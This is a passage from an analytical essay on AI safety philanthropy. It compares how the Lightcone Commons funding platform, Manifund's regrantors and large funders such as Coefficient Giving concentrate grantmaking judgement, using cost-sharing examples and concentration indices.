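Habryka's alternative, which opened in July 2026, is a version of the S-process available to any funder who gives away at least $100,000 a year (*Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Funders can rank projects, evaluators or both, and may bring their own evaluator. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $10 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another with $5 million wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone, bringing its share to about $83,000.

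No funder on the platform can block another's grant, so a donor who distrusts all the incumbents can use their applications and evaluations without their approval. But the lack of a veto exposes the platform to the unilateralist's curse.

The long-serving Anthropic engineer with $1 million would have to do more work on Lightcone Commons than with a pooled fund. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for a funder who has to work out which evaluators to trust, and about 50 for one who wants to choose projects directly. She would also pay a 5% fee, or $50,000, on top of $1 million in grants. Longview charges her nothing because Good Ventures and other donors pay its staff. The evaluators she followed on Lightcone Commons would receive $20,000 of her fee, so she would be paying them, not an incumbent. They would have a different bias, since an evaluator earns more by winning the trust of the largest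 funders.

The largest funders at the launch were already known as AI safety donors. Tallinn planned to give $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million, together around 60% of the money on the first list. The expected total has since grown to about $45 million without a new breakdown, and the platform had published no grants by 1 November. At least 6 of the 15 confirmed evaluators have recently judged grants elsewhere. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares were on Tallinn's 2025 panel, and the blogger Scott Alexander was on the 2024 panel. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI policy researcher, also gives money through Manifund, and Caleb Parikh and Lowe Lundin manage other AI safety funds.

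They may still disagree more than a single organization's staff would. Habryka encourages evaluators to debate and to read each other's assessments, which should improve individual judgements but also make their errors more correlated. Comparing Recommenders' initial and final curves in the S-process could show how much more correlated, because each Recommender may share both. If the curves converged on projects that later did badly, discussion would have spread mistakes.

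### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund gives individuals, whom it calls regrantors, a budget to spend without a committee's agreement, and they explain many of their grants in public. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 14 people who gave away about $2 million between April 2025 and June 2026. Two of them gave only $100 each, and Neel Nanda and Joel Becker, who both work in AI safety research, gave about 40% of the money. Calculated from the list, the concentration index is about 0.12, roughly what it would be if eight people had given equal amounts.

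Their choices were less varied than that suggests. Five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, all in February 2026. The eight largest projects received more than half the money, and seven of them had more than one backer. Grants and the reasons for them are public, so a regrantor can see what the others chose, and why, before deciding.

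But regrantors who agree with one another may still disagree with the incumbent. Four regrantors supported Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a rationality community forum. Good Ventures had reportedly stopped funding that community, and two of the four said Lightcone struggled to get money from the usual sources. Four regrantors also gave Apart Research $115,000 in June 2025, when its funding was about to run out. Founders Pledge's grant to Apart came the following year.

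Regrantors have also followed established funders. *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund's case for regranting, lists among the model's successes a $335,000 grant to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. But it calls this grant "less exciting" than some others because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already provided $2 million.

### Adding donors or adding judges

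The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and Manifund expect to distribute about $117 million in 2026, or 6% of the money in the table. Counting every one of their evaluators as a separate funder would lower the field's index by less than 0.002. How the large organizations use their money matters much more, as three different uses of $200 million illustrate:

| What happens to $200 million | Index for 2026 |
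|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.33 |
| Ten new donors give $20 million each to Coefficient Giving's fund | 0.37 |
| Ten new donors give $20 million each and decide separately | 0.27 |
| Coefficient Giving hands $200 million of its existing budget to ten independent judges | 0.23 |

The last change adds no donors, yet it leaves judgement the least concentrated of the four. The calculation ignores how good the judges are and assumes that the ten are independent.

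Moskovitz has already tried the last approach on a small scale. His contributions to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons come to about $34 million, or 3% of Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion. Expanding the approach to $200 million would require distributing more money than the three multi-judge schemes now do combined, and finding evaluators who don't already sit on one another's panels.
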